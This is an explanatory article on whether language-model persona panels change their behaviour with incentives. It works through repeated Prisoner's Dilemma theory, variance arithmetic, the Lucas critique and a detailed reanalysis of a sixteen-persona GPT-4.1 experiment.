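# Do Language Model Personas Respond to Incentives or Follow Fixed Habits?

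## What a persona prompt is, and what would count as responding

A persona prompt is a short character description that a researcher places before a task when giving the task to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It usually supplies a name, an age, an occupation and a few traits. An invented example:

> You are Marta Lindqvist, 46, a warehouse supervisor. You are agreeable, impatient and reluctant to take risks.

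The task comes after the description and may be a survey question, a product to rate, or the rules of a game with a request to pick one of two moves. The control is the bare model, which is the same model given the same task without the description.

A persona panel is a fixed set of persona prompts, run through one task as if they were a sample of people. A script joins the first description to the task text, sends both to the model, records the answer, and starts over with the next description. In a July 2026 test of sixteen personas, reported in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, Nakajima (2026) kept the task text byte-for-byte identical, so only the persona sentence differed. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes how researchers usually interpret the output. They count each call as one draw from the answers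 that people of that description would give, and add up the draws to estimate how a population would answer.

Models choose their words partly at random, so careful researchers run each persona many times. The answers can then vary in two ways. Between-persona variation comes from differences among the descriptions, and within-persona variation comes from one description producing different choices on repeated runs. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, gave GPT-4 six political descriptions, from socialist to libertarian, and asked how fair it was for a shop to raise the price of a $15 snow shovel after a storm. They tested four new prices and ran each pairing of persona and price 100 times, for 2,400 answers in all. In about half of the 24 pairings, all 100 answers were the same, so those pairings showed no within-persona variation.

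The idea is only a few years old. In *Out of One, Many* (2022; journal version 2023), Argyle, Busby and colleagues used GPT-3, a model from 2020. They wrote first-person backstories from the records of real participants in American surveys (party, race, sex, income, age) and created one simulated respondent for each human one, a method they named silicon sampling. Economists have long given an imaginary rational agent, *Homo economicus*, resources and preferences and worked out what it would do. In a first draft from 2023, also using GPT-3, Horton made the more ambitious proposal of doing this by simulation with a language model, and called the result *Homo silicus*.

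Panels are now used well beyond political science. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, list opinion estimation, market research and questionnaire pretesting among current uses, and note that Esomar, a market-research association, now issues guidance for buyers of synthetic data. Developers of AI agents use simulated customers as test users. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes a tool that builds each user from five personality scores, so a team can create a few hundred impatient users and test its agent on them. *MatrAIx* (2026) presents a pool of 8.3 billion personas for similar purposes.

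Some of these uses only require an estimate of current opinion or behaviour, such as the share of voters who hold some view today. Others require predicting change, such as what customers will do if the price goes up, or whether people will cooperate more if they expect to meet again. A varied panel isn't enough for questions about change, because the individual personas also have to change their behaviour when circumstances change, and by roughly the right amount. A persona's incentive response is the change in its behaviour when payoffs, prices or the chance of future play change, with all else held fixed.

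### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the chance of another round

Testing for a response to incentives requires a task where the incentive is explicit and theory predicts the direction of its effect. The standard choice is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below are from one version in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011), which students played for points worth a fraction of a cent each. Your own payoff is first in each cell.

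| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 40, 40 | 12, 50 |
| **You defect** | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

You earn more by defecting whether your partner cooperates (50 instead of 40) or defects (25 instead of 12). The same is true for your partner, but if you both defect, you each get 25 when you could have had 40 by cooperating. A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever its payoffs rank in this order, from highest to lowest: temptation (50 here), reward (40), punishment (25), and the "sucker's payoff" (12).

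In a single round, a self-interested player has no reason to cooperate. Repeating the game provides one, because a partner can punish a defection in a later round. Players who knew which round was last could defect in it without fear of punishment, so experimenters usually let a random draw after each round determine whether the pair plays again. The chance of another round is called the continuation probability, δ. A game lasts two rounds on average when δ = 0.5 and ten when δ = 0.9.

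To see why δ matters, suppose your partner plays a strategy known as grim: cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for good. If you always cooperate, you earn 40 a round, which comes to 40/(1 − δ) over the expected life of the game. If you defect from the start, you earn 50 once and 25 in every round after that, or 50 + 25δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when

δ ≥ (50 − 40)/(50 − 25) = 0.4.

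At δ = 0.1, cooperating earns about 44 points and defecting about 53. At δ = 0.9, cooperating earns 400 and defecting 275. Compared with cooperating, defecting gains 10 points now but loses 15 in every later round, and a higher δ means more later rounds.

That calculation assumes a partner who is willing to cooperate. Against someone who always defects, opening with cooperation loses 13 points, so a sensible player's choice also depends on beliefs about the partner. Dal Bó and Fréchette calculate how much these beliefs matter when the partner must be either a grim player or a constant defector. With the payoffs above, a player should open with cooperation at δ = 0.5 only if they put the chance of a grim partner above 72 percent. At δ = 0.75 the threshold falls to 27 percent. Higher δ gives a self-interested player more reason to cooperate, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium (neither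 player gains by changing course alone) at every δ. A persona that defects at both δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.75 may therefore correspond to a very pessimistic player, while one that cooperates less as δ rises is harder to justify.

### Habits, rules and responses

A persona with a fixed habit makes the same choice whatever the incentives are. For example, it might defect at every payoff and every δ. A contingent rule is also stable, but the choice it produces depends on circumstances. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, where a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. After the first round, a player who always follows this rule will cooperate with a partner who always cooperates and defect against one who always defects. A persona can therefore follow a stable rule and still respond to its circumstances, so consistency alone is not evidence of a fixed habit.

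Language models do play such rules. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least 90% of games, and tit-for-tat described its play best in every version of the experiment. GPT-5.2 therefore responded to its partner, but we can't tell from this experiment whether it responds to δ, because δ was 0.8 throughout.

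A persona can respond to the other player's moves without responding to incentives, so calling it "responsive" is ambiguous unless we specify what it responds to. Anwar and Georgalos also summarise a 2023 experiment by Kasberger and colleagues in which two GPT-3.5 agents played each other. Their play fitted cooperative strategies, including tit-for-tat, but the rate of cooperation hardly changed when the experimenters altered δ or the reward for cooperating. GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and researchers have since varied δ with newer ones. A persona that plays tit-for-tat at every δ will likewise always cooperate in the first round, so its first-round incentive response to δ will be exactly zero.

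Sensitivity to irrelevant wording differs from responding to incentives, but the two can look the same in raw data. Nakajima tested two ways of telling the bare GPT-4.1, a 2025 model well behind today's best, that the game might continue. Both sentences gave the same odds, so the incentive was the same, but they were worded slightly differently and appeared at different places in the instructions. GPT-4.1 cooperated in 0 of 40 first-round choices with one version and in 37 of 40 with the other. If an experimenter raises δ and also rewords the sentence that announces it, a jump in cooperation may come from the rewording but be reported as a response to δ.

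This gives two conditions. Write p(δ) for the probability that a given persona cooperates in the first round at a given continuation probability. The incentive response is the difference

Δ = p(high δ) − p(low δ).

A change in the persona's behavior counts as a response only if it goes in the direction the incentive implies, here upwards, and if no comparable change appears when the incentive stays the same and only the wording differs. The second condition is easy to neglect because checking it requires extra runs that seem to test nothing.

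Because p is a probability, the experimenter has to estimate it from repeated runs at each δ. A persona that already cooperates every time at low δ cannot cooperate more at high δ, so its Δ of zero is uninformative. The implied direction also depends on an assumption about the persona's goals. Horton and colleagues found that models told to care only about equity chose equal splits of money, following the instruction. A person described as generous to a fault would cooperate even at δ = 0.1, so a flat line is the correct answer for that persona.

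### How much people respond

Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment gives an example of how people respond to incentives. 266 New York University undergraduates each played between 23 and 77 repeated games. Some sessions used δ = 0.5 and others δ = 0.75, and the payoff for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48 points. The table gives the percentage of students who cooperated in the first round, both in their first game and across all games.

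| Payoff for mutual cooperation | First game, δ = 0.5 | First game, δ = 0.75 | All games, δ = 0.5 | All games, δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 34 | 34 | 10 | 26 |
| 40 | 54 | 37 | 19 | 61 |
| 48 | 57 | 57 | 39 | 85 |

Over all games, cooperation rises with δ at each payoff and with the payoff at each δ, as theory suggests. People needed practice to respond this way. In the first game there is hardly any pattern, and the difference in the middle row is the opposite of what theory suggests.

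The same pattern appears in the wider literature. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools the raw data of 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. For one typical set of payoffs, it estimates that raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increases first-round cooperation from 49 to 62 percent in a subject's first game, and from 20 to 81 percent by the fifteenth.

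A persona's response could be judged against the 13-percentage-point response of novices or the 61-point response of practised players. In most designs a persona begins each run with no memory of earlier games, so novices seem the fairer comparison. But Horton and colleagues point out that the training text of these models includes most published social science, which few first-time players have read. It seems reasonable to treat a small positive response as consistent with that of inexperienced people, but to require a much larger one before claiming that personas can stand in for practised players.

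The human evidence is also limited, because each session in the 2011 experiment used a single δ and the table therefore compares different groups of students. It shows that average behavior responds to δ, but not how many individuals would change their play. About a fifth of the students opened every game they played with the same move, and nobody knows what they would have done at the other δ. The survey also reports a later experiment that gives some indirect evidence, in which subjects had to specify their strategy in advance. With the lowest of the three payoffs, "always defect" made up 53 percent of the strategies at δ = 0.5 and 14 percent at δ = 0.9, while tit-for-tat rose from 5 to 39 percent. These are again mostly different people, but a higher δ seems to change the rule people adopt as well as the moves that follow from it.

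Stable types are just as well documented. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) used a public goods game, which is roughly a Prisoner's Dilemma for groups. Four players each receive 20 tokens. Every token a player puts into a common project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the giver loses 0.6 and the group receives 1.6. The 44 students in Zurich filled in a table stating how much they would give for each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. Thirteen students, about 30 percent, were free riders who wrote zero in every row. Twenty-two followed a contingent rule, giving more the more others gave. Six matched the others up to about half the tokens and then gave progressively less. When the experimenters asked for the table again afterwards, with no money at stake, the answers were almost identical. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and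 Volk, 2018) combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 people and found that the original results largely held.

Keeping to one pattern therefore doesn't make a persona unlike a human, but a panel with no free riders would be unusual. Simulated populations do tend to be too uniform. *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) reports no free riders among 540 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro, though the environment offered them nothing to free-ride on.

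Even the human free riders are ambiguous, however. Writing zero in every row could be a fixed habit, since the entries don't change with the others' generosity, or it could be self-interest, since each token given away loses 0.6 whatever the others do. The contribution table alone does not show which, but changing the payoffs could. If each token returned 1.2 to its giver, a self-interested free rider would switch to giving everything, while a habitual one would go on writing zeros.

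## Why matching human averages does not show that personas respond

Researchers often check a persona panel by running it through a task that people have already done. If the averages or distributions agree closely enough, they use the panel for related questions that have no human data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice, known as validate-then-simulate, and argues that a partial match cannot rule out systematic error in the new setting. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) says that resemblance to human data is the default reason for trusting a simulation, even on questions of cause and effect.

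Simple arithmetic shows that matching human averages does not settle whether personas respond to incentives. This holds for any panel and any model, however capable.

### Three panels with the same average

Give each persona i its own first-round cooperation probability pᵢ(d), with d = 0 for the low continuation probability and d = 1 for the high one. Its incentive response is then

Δᵢ = pᵢ(1) − pᵢ(0).

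The panel's average cooperation in a condition, μ(d), is the mean of pᵢ(d) over all its personas.

To describe the spread, score cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Within one condition, the law of total variance splits the variance of the panel's choices into two parts:

total variance = variance of pᵢ across personas + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The variance of pᵢ is the between-persona variation. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the within-persona variation. It is zero if each persona always repeats its own choice, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if every persona cooperates half the time.

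With a yes-or-no choice, the total variance depends only on the average. If persona i cooperates with probability pᵢ and the average of these probabilities is μ, the within-persona variance is μ minus the average of pᵢ², and the between-persona variance is the average of pᵢ² minus μ². The pᵢ² terms cancel in the sum, leaving μ(1 − μ). A panel that matches the human cooperation rate therefore automatically matches the human total variance, and a researcher who reports both as successes is counting the same result twice.

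Now take three invented panels of ten personas, each of which cooperates 50% of the time on average in both conditions.

| Panel | pᵢ(0) | pᵢ(1) | Average in each condition | Between-persona variance | Within-persona variance | Responses Δᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | five at 1, five at 0 | same as before | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | all 0 |
| Coin-flip | all at 0.5 | all at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | all 0 |
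| Switching | five at 0, five at 1 | each persona reversed | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | five at +1, five at −1 |

The total variance is 0.25 throughout. No persona in the habit or coin-flip panel responds to the incentive, although those in the coin-flip panel change their choices from run to run. Every persona in the switching panel responds as strongly as possible, but five cooperate less when δ rises, which is the wrong direction, and their responses cancel those of the other five.

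If a researcher runs each persona once and counts five cooperators, the result fits all three panels, because the habit and switching panels always give exactly five and the coin-flip panel does so about a quarter of the time. Running each persona repeatedly would identify the coin-flip panel. It would not distinguish the other two within a single condition, because in either condition both have five personas that always cooperate and five that always defect. To tell them apart, the researcher has to run the same personas in both conditions and track each persona's choices.

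This also limits what we can learn from checking whether personas differ from one another as much as people do. For the sixteen GPT-4.1 personas that Nakajima tested, estimates of the share of variance that lies between personas range from about 47 to 96 percent, depending on the statistical assumptions. On its own, even the highest estimate is consistent with either personas that follow fixed habits or personas that change their choices when incentives change.

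### The same gap in human experiments

Experimenters who work with people can't rule out a human equivalent of the switching panel. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a website that shows some users version A and others version B, and half of each group clicks. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have led half of the users to click when they otherwise wouldn't have and stopped the other half from clicking. A larger experiment of the same design would not show which happened, because nobody sees what a user who got version B would have done with version A.

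The averages do set limits, however. Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the shares of people who say yes in the two conditions. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, give the standard bounds on the share who would switch from yes to no:

max(μ₀ − μ₁, 0) ≤ share switching from yes to no ≤ min(μ₀, 1 − μ₁).

The upper limit holds because these switchers all say yes in the first condition and no in the second, so they can't outnumber either group. If both averages are 50%, anywhere from none to half of the population could be switching from yes to no. If we assume that people who tend to say yes in one condition also tend to say yes in the other, the maximum falls to μ₀(1 − μ₁), or 25% here.

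We can learn something about individuals from a large average effect, as these bounds show for Dal Bó and Fréchette's students. At the middle payoff, their cooperation rate was 19% at δ = 0.5 and 61% at δ = 0.75. If we treat these figures as the shares of one population that would cooperate in a single game at each δ, then between 42% and 61% of people would switch from defecting to cooperating as δ rises, and up to 19% would switch the other way.

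The same reasoning applies to personas. No Δᵢ can be greater than 1, so if a fixed panel's true average rises by 0.42, at least 42 percent of its personas must have a positive response. An average effect of zero is much less informative, because it can occur when no persona responds or when strong responses in opposite directions cancel out.

One advantage of persona panels over human samples is that a researcher can put every persona through both conditions, as *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) points out. Because each run starts afresh, repeated runs give a direct estimate of each Δᵢ. However, the estimate is for the prompt, and not necessarily for one stable simulated person. The paper notes that a short description such as "a 30-year-old man" covers a range of possible people.

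### How much a loose match lets through

Researchers don't expect a simulated average to equal the human one exactly, so they set a tolerance. Nakajima's criterion, registered before the data came in, was that the panel's cooperation rate should lie between 0.36 and 0.63 in each condition. A panel can meet this criterion with any average effect from −0.27 (a fall from the top of the band to the bottom) to +0.27 (a rise from the bottom to the top). More generally, if the accepted bands for the two conditions are [ℓ₀, u₀] and [ℓ₁, u₁], passing both shows only that the average effect lies between ℓ₁ − u₀ and u₁ − ℓ₀. Nakajima makes this argument about his own criterion.

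This band is a poor test of whether personas respond to incentives. Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2016 survey estimated that novices rose from 49 to 62 percent and practised players from 20 to 81 percent. A panel that matched the novices would pass, but so would one that moved in the wrong direction, from 62 to 49, or one that stayed at 55 throughout. A panel that matched the practised players would fail in both conditions.

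Personas with fixed habits can easily match the human average. If each of sixteen personas either always or never cooperates, the panel's average falls inside the band whenever six to ten of them cooperate, and it stays there at every δ.

Narrowing the band helps less than one might expect because the errors in the two conditions can add up. If the simulated average is within ε₀ of the human average in one condition and within ε₁ in the other, the simulated effect can be wrong by as much as ε₀ + ε₁. For the 13-point effect among novices, matching both averages to within 5 percentage points still allows any simulated effect from 3 to 23 points. If the human effect were 8 points, the simulated effect could be anywhere from −2 to 18 points, so it could have the wrong sign. The match guarantees the right sign only when the two tolerances add up to less than the human effect. A tolerance that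 is tight enough for describing current behaviour can therefore be too loose for predicting a small change.

### What an exact match would settle

If the simulated and human averages agreed exactly in both conditions, the average effects would agree too, because the average effect is μ(1) − μ(0). This is an exception to the argument so far, and such a panel would be adequate for someone who only wants the average effect of moving between those two conditions.

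This exception is narrow, however. Establishing the match requires human data from both conditions, and anyone who has those data already knows the human effect. The match also may not hold for a third value of δ or for different payoffs. Sampling error makes the match hard to establish in the first place. With 100 independent choices per condition and cooperation near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points, which is as large as the whole effect among novices.

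Even an exact match with human averages does not show how individual personas respond. The habit and switching panels would both match a human population with 50% cooperation in each condition, but their average effects can differ once someone changes the mix of personas, for instance to represent a different group of customers. If the switching panel had seven personas that switch to cooperation and three that switch to defection, cooperation would rise from 30% to 70% between conditions, an average effect of +0.4 instead of zero. Changing the mix of the habit panel would change its level of cooperation, but its average effect would stay at zero.

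If every persona in a panel follows a fixed habit, every Δᵢ is zero, and the average can change between conditions only if the panel's composition changes. To match the practised players' cooperation rates of 20 percent at the low δ and 81 percent at the high one, a researcher with 100 such personas would need 20 that always cooperate in the first condition and 81 in the second. A researcher who selected or tuned the personas separately for each condition could therefore match both averages exactly, even if no persona responded to the change in δ.

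Using the same descriptions in both conditions prevents this, at least for the traits that the descriptions state. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), which sets out when simulated outcomes can replace human ones, also assumes that the simulated users and the human participants have the same mix of recorded characteristics. Drawing the profiles from the same population meets this assumption. Unstated traits are harder to hold constant because the text of the intervention may change them. This user drift amounts to a hidden change of composition.

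### The Lucas critique

Economists had a similar argument about their own models in the 1970s. Their large statistical models forecast the next few quarters well, and governments also used them to compare long-term policies. Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that success at forecasting was no evidence that the models could compare policies reliably. Economists estimated the models' coefficients from past behaviour and treated them as fixed. But the coefficients reflected decisions by firms and households, who act partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy could change them.

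In one of Lucas's examples, suppliers produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each mistakes part of a general price rise for stronger demand for their own product. As long as average inflation stays the same, the data show a stable relationship between higher inflation and higher output. If the government tries to exploit this by raising inflation permanently, suppliers come to expect the higher rate and the extra output disappears. Forecasts that ignore such changes in expectations can be far off. In another example, Lucas calculates that a tax credit for investment has roughly 4.5 times as much effect when firms expect it to last a year, and to return only after about five more, as when they expect it to be permanent.

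Nakajima applies the comparison to synthetic participants. A panel that matches human averages under one set of incentives is like a model that fits the data from one policy. We can't infer from either fit what happens after the incentives or policy change. Part of Lucas's remedy also applies to personas. He wanted economists to estimate how behaviour depends on the policy in force, which here means measuring pᵢ at several values of δ.

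The analogy does not extend to the reason for the failure. Lucas assumes that people follow optimal decision rules, which change with their circumstances, so the economist's equations become wrong when people adapt. A panel of personas with fixed habits would give wrong predictions because the simulated people don't adapt. Lucas's argument doesn't imply that personas choose optimally, or that they don't, so it gives us a reason to test their responses without predicting the result. Nakajima also offers it only as a way of organising the problem.

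Horton and colleagues think the Lucas critique favours language models over the agents in older economic simulations, because those agents followed rules that a programmer had written, whereas a language model can reason about a new situation. That is a good reason to think that personas *could* respond to incentives, but it doesn't show that a particular persona does. Horton and colleagues also say that firm conclusions about people require human data for comparison.

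Horton and colleagues also discuss a 2024 study in which Vafa and colleagues trained a language model on New York taxi rides until it predicted routes with high accuracy. The street map implied by its predictions left out real streets and included invented ones, and its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers introduced detours. Horton and colleagues respond that models trained on a broad range of tasks tend to perform better, and that it is unclear how far the most capable models share this weakness. Even a model that represents the incentives accurately could still play a character who ignores them.

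## A test of sixteen personas in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In the July 2026 study, Nakajima ran sixteen personas on GPT-4.1 and tracked each one separately. The personas cover every combination of two age bands and three traits with two settings each, and each persona also has a name and an occupation. The descriptions don't mention the game, its payoffs or a recommended move, although the traits bear on whether someone would cooperate. Every persona played at continuation probabilities (δ) of 0.10 and 0.90 under two wordings of the instructions, for a total of 64 combinations of persona, δ and wording.

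Nakajima ran six episodes for each combination. An episode is one repeated game with the same persona in both seats, so it produces two first-round choices. Each combination therefore has 12 choices, and the panel's average in each condition is taken over 192 choices. Before collecting these data, Nakajima registered the criteria for success and his predictions, and sealed a draft of the paper's discussion section.

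### How much the personas differed

The table shows the percentage of first-round choices that were cooperative, for the whole panel and for each of Nakajima's two halves.

| Condition | All sixteen | Eight cooperative-leaning | Eight defect-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A, δ = 0.10 | 34.9 | 61.5 | 8.3 |
| Wording A, δ = 0.90 | 43.2 | 68.8 | 17.7 |
| Wording B, δ = 0.10 | 42.7 | 76.0 | 9.4 |
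| Wording B, δ = 0.90 | 50.5 | 86.5 | 14.6 |

Three of the four panel averages fall inside the reference band of 36 to 63 percent, and the fourth misses it by about one percentage point. The gap between the cooperative-leaning half of the panel and the other half is 51 to 72 points in every row. In a further condition, a single-round game with a "Community" framing, the cooperative-leaning personas cooperated 69 percent of the time and the others 2 percent, a gap of 67 points.

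The personas differ in name and occupation as well as traits, so Nakajima does not attribute these gaps to any particular trait. Other evidence suggests that personality words matter, including in a newer model. Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) gave personality prompts to GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. According to *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026), agreeableness led to cooperation in all three. The same paper cites a 2014 experiment by Kagel and McGee in which agreeableness also predicted cooperation among people. These results concern which personas cooperate more, and personas with fixed habits could produce them just as well as personas that respond to incentives.

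Most of Nakajima's personas cooperated either almost always or almost never. He counted how many of the 96 pairs of persona and condition (sixteen personas in six conditions) had a cooperation rate statistically distinguishable from both extremes. The count was 14 under the original rule, and 11 and 19 under two alternative methods.

An exploratory comparison gives no sign that more randomness would have loosened the personas' habits. The main runs used a temperature of 0.7, the setting that controls how freely a model departs from its most likely next word. For 13 of the pairs, Nakajima also tried temperatures of 1.0 and 1.3. The average unpredictability of a persona's choices fell from 0.45 bits at 0.7 to 0.26 at 1.0 and 0.29 at 1.3, where a fair coin flip has 1 bit. However, the higher temperatures had only about half as many choices.

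Nakajima also compared the spread across personas with the spread across people. The standard deviation of the personas' cooperation rates was between 0.42 and 0.48, where the maximum possible is 0.5. He derived human values of 0.41 at δ = 0.5 and 0.31 at δ = 0.75 from the strategies that Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated for their students. The comparison is rough because the two experiments differ in payoffs, continuation probabilities and practice, but the personas were at least not too similar to one another.

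### Three estimates of the between-persona share

Nakajima gives three ranges for the between-persona share of the variance in the same data: 85–96 percent, 63–71 percent and 47–53 percent. The range depends on what one concludes when a persona does the same thing in all six of its episodes.

The highest range comes from taking the observed frequencies nearly at face value. This method treats a persona that defected in all six episodes as one that always defects, with no within-persona variation. That is probably too confident, because after six defections in six independent trials, the standard 95% interval for the true cooperation rate still runs from 0 to 46 percent.

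The lower ranges come from Bayesian estimates, which start with an assumption about what is plausible and update it with the data. In the first round of an episode, neither seat, one seat or both seats can cooperate. Nakajima starts as if each persona had already played a few imaginary episodes, split evenly among these three outcomes. One version, known as the Jeffreys prior, adds half an episode of each outcome, and the other adds a whole episode of each. Both versions move an extreme persona's estimate towards the middle, and the effect is large because the persona has only six real episodes.

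An invented panel makes the size of this effect clear. Suppose that eight personas cooperated in every episode and eight never did. Score an episode as 0, ½ or 1 by the share of seats that cooperated. With half an imaginary episode of each outcome, the estimated average for a persona that never cooperated is

(½ × ½ + ½ × 1) / 7.5 = 0.10,

and for one that always cooperated it is 0.90. The variance between personas is then 0.4² = 0.16. The imaginary episodes also give each persona a within-persona variance of about 0.073, although none of them ever wavered. The between-persona share comes to 0.16/0.233, or 69 percent. The next table repeats the calculation for the other assumptions.

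| Starting assumption | Nakajima's estimates (%) | Invented panel of perfect habits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequencies nearly at face value | 85–96 | 100 |
| Half an imaginary episode of each outcome | 63–71 | 69 |
| One imaginary episode of each outcome | 47–53 | 50 |

A panel of completely fixed personas would therefore produce much the same Bayesian estimates as the real one. The estimate of roughly 50 percent is not evidence that half of the variation came from wavering, because the method cannot give a high estimate from only six episodes per persona. With sixty episodes each, the invented panel would score 96 percent under the Jeffreys prior and 92 percent under the other. The real panel included some personas with intermediate rates, and Nakajima is cautious, noting that whether most of the variation lies between personas depends on the prior.

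### The response to δ

Raising δ from 0.10 to 0.90 increased the panel's average cooperation by 8.3 percentage points under wording A and by 7.8 points under wording B, as the incentive implies. Cooperation rose in both halves of the panel. It increased by 7 points under wording A and 10 under wording B among the cooperative-leaning personas, and by 9 and 5 points among the defect-leaning ones.

The estimates are very uncertain, however, with Nakajima's 95% intervals running from −17 to +33 points for wording A and from −18 to +33 for wording B. The intervals are wide because he used a conservative method that carries the uncertainty about each persona's six episodes into the average. The result is compatible with a moderate fall, no response, or a rise four times as large as the one observed.

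The result is also compatible with the 13-point rise that Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated for novices over almost the same change in δ. Their survey also covers two early experiments in which people played a single game at each δ against a preset strategy. In the 1978 experiment, first-round cooperation rose from 19 to 36 percent. In the 1983 experiment, it was 18 percent at the low δ, 37 percent at δ = 0.5 and 29 percent at the high δ. An 8-point rise in a persona panel would not be unusual among these results.

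For people with practice, the same survey estimates a rise of 39 points by the seventh game and 61 by the fifteenth, both above Nakajima's intervals. His payoffs were different, so this isn't a formal rejection, but it counts against using this panel to stand in for experienced players. For novices, the data can't distinguish a panel that responds about as much as people do from one that doesn't respond at all.

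At the same δ, the personas cooperated 7 or 8 points more often under wording B than under wording A. Raising the chance of another round from one in ten to nine in ten had about the same effect, an 8-point rise. Any experiment that raises δ must also change the prompt, if only by a digit. Since a change in wording alone can shift cooperation this much, the 8-point rise does not yet show that the personas took the incentive into account.

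In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had 100 students at the University of California, Irvine, each play 24 repeated games, four at each of six continuation probabilities (δ) from 0.1 to 0.7. The opponent was a computer program, and the students knew that it played the grim strategy. With these payoffs, a player who wants to maximise earnings should cooperate when δ is above 0.5 and defect when it is below.

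First-round cooperation rose from 9.5 percent at δ = 0.1 to 76 percent at δ = 0.7. Few students had a fixed habit. Two cooperated throughout all 24 games, one defected throughout, and five came within two games of doing one or the other. The remaining 92 varied their play, though often not optimally, and only two students made the best choice every time.

Unlike Nakajima's personas, these students passed a quiz on the rules, gained experience over many games and knew exactly how their opponent would behave. Knowing the opponent's behavior probably matters a great deal. Duffy and colleagues calculate from Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates that, against human partners, inexperienced players would go only from 45.5 to 56 percent over the same range of δ. In an ordinary two-player game, a player who doubts that the other will cooperate can defect at δ = 0.90 without making a mistake. If the sixteen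 personas played an opponent that the prompt described as a grim player, defection at δ = 0.90 would be much harder to explain as caution.

### Persona p13

An average can hide a few responsive personas, so Nakajima's registered plan included a search for them. He predicted that no persona would clearly respond to δ. A persona counted against this prediction only if the rise in its cooperation rate between the two values of δ passed a statistical test. The rate also had to be away from 0% and 100% at both values, so that a floor or ceiling could not distort the comparison.

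One persona, p13, met both conditions under wording A. Its first-round cooperation rose from 4 of 12 choices (33 percent) at δ = 0.10 to 9 of 12 (75 percent) at δ = 0.90. A single genuine case would refute the claim that no persona responds. The discussion section that Nakajima had sealed in advance therefore presented such a case as the experiment's main finding, and as more convincing because it contradicted the author's prediction.

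The rule's weakness was that it counted the experiment as a success if any of 32 candidates (sixteen personas under two wordings) passed, without correcting for the added risk of a lucky pass. If 32 independent candidates each had a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass in 81 percent of experiments. The true risk was lower because most candidates were too close to an extreme to qualify. AI systems that Nakajima used as critical reviewers spotted the problem after he had recorded the result.

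Nakajima then reanalysed the data with a permutation test. If δ makes no difference, the labels "0.10" and "0.90" are interchangeable between episodes. He shuffled these labels 200,000 times and recorded, for each shuffle, the largest rise that any qualifying persona showed. This gives the distribution of the largest rise expected by chance, accounting for the search across personas. He tried three rules for deciding which personas qualify.

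| Rule for qualifying | Largest qualifying rise | Shuffles with a rise at least as large |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule, treating every choice as independent | p13, +42 points | 5.9% |
| Approximate intervals based on episodes | p13, +42 points | 4.3% |
| Exact intervals based on episodes | p05, +8 points | 77% |

The episode-based rules allow for the possibility that the two choices within a game are related, which would make 12 choices less informative than 12 independent ones. By the usual 5 percent standard, p13 narrowly fails under the original rule and narrowly passes under the approximate one. The pass cannot confirm the finding, because Nakajima specified all three analyses after he knew about the problem.

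The exact rule narrowly excludes p13. A persona qualifies only if its intervals lie between 5 and 95 percent, and p13's reached down to 4.7 percent at the low δ and up to 95.4 percent at the high δ. This does not refute p13's response, because the exact test could not have confirmed a response in any persona. With six episodes in each condition, a persona can qualify only if its observed average is between 33 and 67 percent. The largest rise a qualifying persona can show is therefore 33 points, less than p13 showed. Even then, about 7.5 percent of the shuffles would have produced a rise at least as large, which misses the usual 5 percent standard. The exact rule would also have excluded a persona with the strongest possible response, one that never cooperated at δ = 0.10 and always cooperated at δ = 0.90.

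Nakajima now treats p13 as a target for replication. If the true rates are 33 and 75 percent, about 25 independent choices at each δ would give a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference in a test of p13 alone. But p13 stood out as the best of 32 candidates, so part of its rise is probably luck. If the real rise is half as large, the test would need about 115 choices at each δ, which is still a small experiment for a language model.

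The panel's average depends noticeably on p13. Under wording A, the panel made 16 more cooperative choices at the high δ than at the low one, and p13 accounts for five of them. Cooperation among the other fifteen personas rose by about 6 points on average.

### What moved the bare model

GPT-4.1 without a persona never cooperated in the first round under the original instructions, at any δ that Nakajima tested. This seemingly fixed habit of defecting depended on a single sentence in the instructions.

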